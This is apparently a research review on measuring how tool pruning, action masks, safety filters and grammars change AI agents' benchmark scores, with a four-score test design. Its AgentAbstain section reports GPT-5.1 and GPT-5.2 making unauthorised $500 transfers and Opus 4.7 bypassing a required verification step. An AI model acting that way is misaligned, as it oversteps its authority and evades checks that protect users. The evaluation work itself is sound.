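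In the first test with the new tools, GitHub's code review agent browsed the whole codebase instead of investigating the proposed change. GitHub rewrote the instructions to tell the agent to start from the change, search narrowly and read only the relevant lines. In production, reviews then cost about 20% less than with the old tools, with no loss of quality that GitHub considered serious. If the company had stopped after the first test, it would have blamed the new tools for a problem with the instructions. Similar instructions didn't bring the same benefit to Copilot's command-line assistant, whose tasks often require broader exploration.

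These results suggest that stronger models need less help from special commands and depend less on someone removing unsuitable tools. But the results for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 show that the benefit hasn't disappeared. Removing a "delete file" tool for safety does little if the agent can still delete files through a shell, so preventing that would require a shield or restricted permissions.

### When the needed tool is missing

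An agent that lacks a tool it needs should notice, then tell the user or find an acceptable alternative. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent has what it needs, and in the other, a single change means it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts scores zero.

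Missing tools were the easiest of the eight kinds of problem, with an average score of 67% across 17 models. Scores ranged from 38% for GPT-4o to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In pairs where they completed the normal task, Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 always held back when the tool was missing. GPT-5.5 failed to hold back in 22% of such pairs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 43%. Each kind of problem had only 30 to 39 pairs, so small differences mean little.

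GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing but still made unauthorised transfers of $500. In another case, Opus 4.7 used an alternative tool to bypass a verification step the task required.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a widely used test of tool calling, includes 200 conversations in which a needed function is missing for one turn. In another 200, the user leaves out a detail, such as which stock to buy. In both cases the model is supposed to ask for what is missing, and the user's next message supplies it. But Liu and Han (2026) found in *Asking Earns Nothing* that the scoring software skips the turn where the model should ask. A guess on that turn affects the score only if it causes an error later. The user's messages are also fixed in advance, so if the model asks again on a later turn when it should act, it gets no answer and fails the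 conversation.

Liu and Han therefore scored the skipped turn themselves. They matched 223 of these conversations with complete versions of the same requests and checked whether the model tried to change anything, for example by placing an order or deleting a file. They counted a call to the missing function as an attempt. The table's percentages pool conversations with a missing function and those with a missing detail.

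| Model | Acts when nothing is missing | Holds back when something is missing | Average of the two | Official score on the incomplete versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 32.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 58.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 | 52.0 |
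| Gemma 4 E4B | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 | 22.9 |

The models still attempted the request in 22% to 48% of the incomplete cases. Some of these attempts were reasonable, because the model used other functions to reach the same result or did only the part of the request that was still possible. Giving credit for the reasonable attempts raised the averages by 3 to 5 points.

GPT-5.4 made the best decisions but had the second-lowest official score. When Liu and Han added a line telling the model to act without asking, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, but its decisions did not detectably improve. Part of the official penalty exists because the user does not answer questions. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a simulated user who could answer, models that asked questions gained up to four points.

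The official score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model notices a missing tool. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) reports that training raised two small models' scores on the missing-function conversations from 0% to 15.6% and from 11.7% to 31.7%. The models may have learned to notice the missing function or only become better at the rest of the conversation.

A missing tool is harder to notice when a similar one is available. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) trained a small model to decline requests when the tool they needed was missing. On BFCL prompts where no function fitted but one had a plausible name, the model declined no more often than before, and on one set it declined less often (66% instead of 74%). It had learned to decline when there was a gap in the list, and here the plausibly named function seemed to fill the gap. Training with plausible but unsuitable tools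 raised correct refusals on the other set from 75.0% to 89.6%, but this only returned the model to its level before any of this training.

When retrieval misses the right tool, it still returns the closest matches, so the model is likely to receive a short list of plausible but unsuitable tools. The software can also force the model to call one of them by writing the start of the call. The model then can't output a request for help, even if it detects the mistake.

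## How to test whether a gain depends on the constraint

When software forces a model to call a tool, the result can't show whether the model would have called it anyway. Testing this requires running the same model without the forcing. Finding out what training contributed also requires a second agent trained without the constraint.

### Four scores

The basic design is to train one agent with the constraint and another without it, then test each both ways. In the symbols below, the first digit stands for training and the second for testing, and 1 means the constraint was on.

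| | Tested with the constraint | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the constraint | $S_{11}$ | $S_{10}$ |
| Trained without it | $S_{01}$ | $S_{00}$ |

A study that compares a masked agent with an unmasked one reports $S_{11}-S_{00}$, which mixes the effects of training and testing. The other two scores separate them:

$$S_{11}-S_{00} = (S_{11}-S_{01}) + (S_{01}-S_{00}) = (S_{11}-S_{10}) + (S_{10}-S_{00})$$

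- $S_{11}-S_{01}$ gives both agents the constraint, so it isolates the effect of training with it.
- $S_{01}-S_{00}$ is the help that the constraint gives at test time to an agent that never trained with it.
- $S_{11}-S_{10}$ is the dependence gap, the part of a constraint-trained agent's score that disappears with the constraint.
- $S_{10}-S_{00}$ takes the constraint away from both agents and shows which kind of training prepared them better to act alone.

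Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured all four. A simulated quadrotor had five seconds to fly a figure of eight and could earn a return of at most 250. A safety filter changed the quadrotor's commands as little as possible to keep it within limits on position, speed and tilt.

| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | 214.1 | 31.2 |
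| Trained without it | 200.2 | 222.1 |

The dependence gap is 183 points, even though the two controllers score about the same in the usual comparison (214.1 against 222.1). Training with the filter raised the drone's score by 14 points when it flew with a filter and lowered it by 191 points when it flew without one.

The two controllers' training differed in more than the filter. The filter-trained controller also started every episode from a safe state and received a penalty that grew with the size of each correction. When the researchers penalised the other controller for breaking the limits, its score with the filter rose to 210.3, which narrowed the 14-point gap to about 4 points.

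The score of 222.1 also needs careful interpretation, because the position limits were 5% tighter than the figure of eight. A drone that followed the path perfectly would break them. Every controller broke some limits once the filter was off, so a test like this should count violations as well as return.

With a correction penalty ten times as large, the filter-trained controller averaged 210.7 both with and without the filter. The larger penalty closed the average gap and lowered the score by only 3.4 points. But the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50 without the filter, so some flights must have gone much worse. An average gap of zero therefore doesn't show that every copy of the agent can perform well without the filter.

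### The score that is usually missing

Research on masking most often omits $S_{01}$, the score of an agent trained without the mask and then tested with it. Huang and Ontañón never gave a mask to their penalised agents. Zabounidis and colleagues list the same scores and standard deviations for their unmasked agents under the true and the predicted mask, which suggests that they tested these agents once, without a mask, and entered the results in both columns.

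The missing score, from testing the agent trained without the mask with the mask on, would help explain the masked hybrid network's small lead in Craftax, 45.6 to 43.9. If that score were also 45.6, training with the mask would have added nothing to the final score, and the lead would come from the steps the mask saves during the test. If it were still 43.9, the lead would come from training.

Studies of language models usually omit the top row instead. They take a model trained without a grammar and test it with and without one. Tuccio and colleagues trained with a grammar, but a complete design would also need a model trained with the same reinforcement learning and no grammar.

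Another useful control is a policy that chooses at random among the actions the constraint allows. In the paint shop problem, Stappert and colleagues compared their agents with such a policy, which followed the same rules as the masks. Its score shows how much the rules achieve without learning.

### Measuring forbidden mass

If removing the constraint is unsafe, forbidden mass (the probability that the unmasked logits give to forbidden actions) still provides some of the same information with the constraint on. The software already has the unmasked logits when it applies the mask, so it only needs to log them.

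Suppose an agent puts 2% of its probability on forbidden actions at each of 50 independent steps. If a forbidden action does nothing, removing the mask costs the agent about 50 × 0.02 = 1 step. If a single violation ends the task, the agent fails with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The same 2% is therefore trivial in µRTS and disastrous at the top of a flight of stairs.

When the forbidden mass $F_t$ varies from step to step, the product $\prod_t (1-F_t)$ replaces $0.98^{50}$. Averaged over many masked episodes, this product gives the chance that the agent would finish without a violation if the mask were off, as long as the agent samples its actions from its probabilities.

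The average forbidden mass, or the average probability an agent puts on forbidden actions, can be misleading. An agent with a forbidden mass of 1 on one of 50 steps and 0 on the rest averages 2%, but it always fails at that step. If forbidden actions do nothing there, the agent never gets past it.

For an agent that always takes its most probable action, the total forbidden probability matters less than which actions it falls on. A total of 0.4 spread over 40 actions may never affect such an agent, while 0.3 on its most probable action affects it every time. The logs cover only states that the masked agent visits, so we can't use them to measure how well it would recover from a mistake.

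Forbidden mass also differs from the tightness of the mask. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang and colleagues measure tightness with "free_bits", the sum over all steps of the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted tokens. A step with 32,451 permitted tokens contributes about 15 bits, and a step with one contributes none. But if the model gives one token nearly all the probability, a mask that permits only that token removes almost no probability, while a mask that bans only that token removes nearly all of it.

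### Masks with deliberate mistakes

A tester can also leave the mask on and make it slightly wrong, which can reveal differences between agents that score the same under a perfect mask. Suppose a faulty mask lets through a tenth of the forbidden probability at each step. An agent with a forbidden mass of 0.02 would then take a forbidden action on about 0.2% of steps, and at least once in about 10% of 50-step episodes. An agent with a forbidden mass of 0.67, like the half-trained taxi in the corner, would take one on about 17% of steps, and almost certainly at least once in 50 steps.

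The opposite mistake, blocking a permitted action, shows whether the agent has a reasonable second choice, such as a detour when its usual route is closed.

Random mistakes are easy to produce but may be unrealistically mild, since real ones tend to cluster in unfamiliar situations, as they did for the early Road Runner Blocker. An outdated rule list, a delayed sensor reading or a learned predictor would give a more realistic test. Zabounidis and colleagues in effect ran such a test when they used predicted masks, which reduced their best agent's return by 11%.

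Stappert and colleagues used imperfect masks during both training and testing. Their results show how a flawed mask affects learning, which is a different question from how a trained agent performs when its mask becomes inaccurate.

### Changed rules and missing actions

An agent can also depend on a particular version of the mask. Suppose someone removes one of Taxi's internal walls and updates the mask correctly. In the square to the west of the old wall, "east" was always forbidden, so its value in the tutorial's masked agent is still the initial zero. The same is true of "west" in the square on the other side. Once the agent has tried every other permitted action in both squares, those actions all have negative values, because the tutorial's code never records the 20 points for a delivery. Zero is then the highest value in each square, so without further training the taxi will drive back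 and forth through the gap until the episode times out.

The four-score design would miss this failure, because the mask is on and correct. An agent trained without the mask would probably ignore the gap, because it would have learned that driving into the wall wastes time. A changed-rule test detects habits that fit only the old rules, but it can't show how quickly more training would fix them.

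Language models face changing rules too. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies decoding when new grammar rules become available after the model has written part of its text. To test how a model responds to a rule change, someone could rename a field or replace the permitted answers, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they banned "positive" and "negative". The prompt should change to match, because contradictory instructions may otherwise account for some of the fall in accuracy, as they may have in that test.

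To find out what an agent lost when an action was removed, a tester can restore the action and set a task that needs it. The agent will fail without the action because the task requires it, so only failure after the action is restored shows that the agent can't yet use it. To show that ordinary training would have taught the skill, the tester also needs a second agent that had the action throughout training. If the designer deleted the action instead of masking it, the network has no output for it, so the first agent will need some retraining before the test. The amount of retraining it needs to catch up with the second agent then measures the loss.

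### Changing only the decoder

For a language model, a fair test of the mask compares results with constrained decoding on and off, keeping the prompt and everything else the same. Otherwise, an effect of the prompt's wording could be mistaken for an effect of the mask.

Lee and colleagues compared answers question by question with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where two conditions disagree. If a mask makes 30 correct answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right on a 500-question benchmark, accuracy falls by four points, which would rarely happen by chance. If the counts are 130 and 110, accuracy falls by the same amount, but chance could easily explain the drop.

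They applied the test to 72 combinations of open model, task and format. In 39 of them, accuracy differed significantly from free text in at least one condition. The difference appeared without the mask in 36 of these, and only with the mask in the other three.

An equal-prompt test measures the mask's effect under one prompt. A mask that does little harm with a good prompt can still be very harmful with a bad one, since Lee and colleagues left out the combination of a mask and no format instructions because it produced incoherent text. The test also can't show how a model would behave if it had trained with the grammar.

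### Training for long enough

Two agents with the same training budget may differ only because one learns more slowly. Training both until the unmasked agent levels off avoids this problem. In µRTS, doubling the budget raised the penalised agents' score from almost nothing to more than 30 points on the 10×10 map.

It can be hard to tell when an agent has levelled off. Stopping the Craftax experiment in its first 100 million steps could have made valid action suppression look like a permanent limit. Longer training can show that an unmasked agent catches up, but if the agent still lags, more training can't prove that it always will.

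Researchers also have to decide whether to compare training runs by number of steps or by computing time. In the drone simulation, training with the filter reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, but each step took five times as long to compute, so training took about twice as long overall. On a physical drone, where steps take real time and crashes are expensive, needing fewer steps would matter more.

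### When a large gap matters

A large dependence gap is harmless if the constraint is permanent and reliable, as when a game engine supplies the legal moves at every turn. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make the same point about their drone: an agent may come to depend on its filter, but this isn't a problem as long as the filter stays on.

The gap matters when an agent moves from a simulator to hardware, where the mask may be hard or impossible to compute. Even a filter that still runs on hardware can become less reliable there. The drone filter needs an upper bound on the errors in its model of the drone's motion. The largest error on the real drone was about six times the largest in simulation. Because there were many outliers, the researchers set the bound at less than half the largest real error. A controller that rarely needs correction is safer behind such a filter than one that needs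 it constantly.

Some designers plan to remove the constraint. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) suggests that designers may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy. A designer first needs to check that the policy is safe without the shield, since an agent can be optimal while a shield constantly corrects it. Software updates can also remove or alter a constraint by accident, and the people running the agent may not notice until its score falls.

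A gap between scores with and without the constraint also matters for claims about the model alone, even if the constraint is always in place. A chess score earned with a legal-move list fairly measures the whole system, but it doesn't show that the model keeps track of the board.

### Reporting the harness with the score

A reader can only make these distinctions if the published score comes with a description of the constraint. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that comparisons between models on long tasks aren't valid without such a description. In their example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among six leading models with the standardised harness.

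Their broader claim, that the harness often matters more than the choice of model, is harder to establish from such examples. The difference between two harnesses depends on which two are compared, and a bad enough harness can make it arbitrarily large. A harness also controls what the model sees and when it retries, so a difference between harnesses doesn't measure the effect of pruning alone. One of their examples does involve pruning. The software company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100% with the same model.

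Zhang and colleagues accept either testing every model with the same disclosed harness or testing every model with several harnesses and reporting how the results vary. The four-score design is a small version of the second approach. The drone filter raised one controller's score by 183 points and lowered the other's by 22, so one harness may not be enough.

Current papers often disclose too little. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) began with two published scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart. One came from the benchmark's official agent loop and the other from a custom one, and the official loop had changed in the meantime. The audit scored papers from 0 to 1 on how much they disclosed. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older benchmarks without agents averaged 0.66. Twelve papers are a small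 sample, and nobody has established what a realistic top score would be.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends releasing the harness, stating which capability the benchmark measures, and reporting statistical significance and suitable baselines. With the harness, other researchers can turn a constraint off and measure the missing scores themselves. They would still need to know whether the constraint was on during training and what happened when the agent chose a forbidden action.

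Government guidance on agents is recent. The US standards agency NIST released a draft on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary guidance for testing both language models and agents. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations. It refers readers to the NIST document and a protocol from the evaluation group METR for questions such as how to design an agent's scaffolding.
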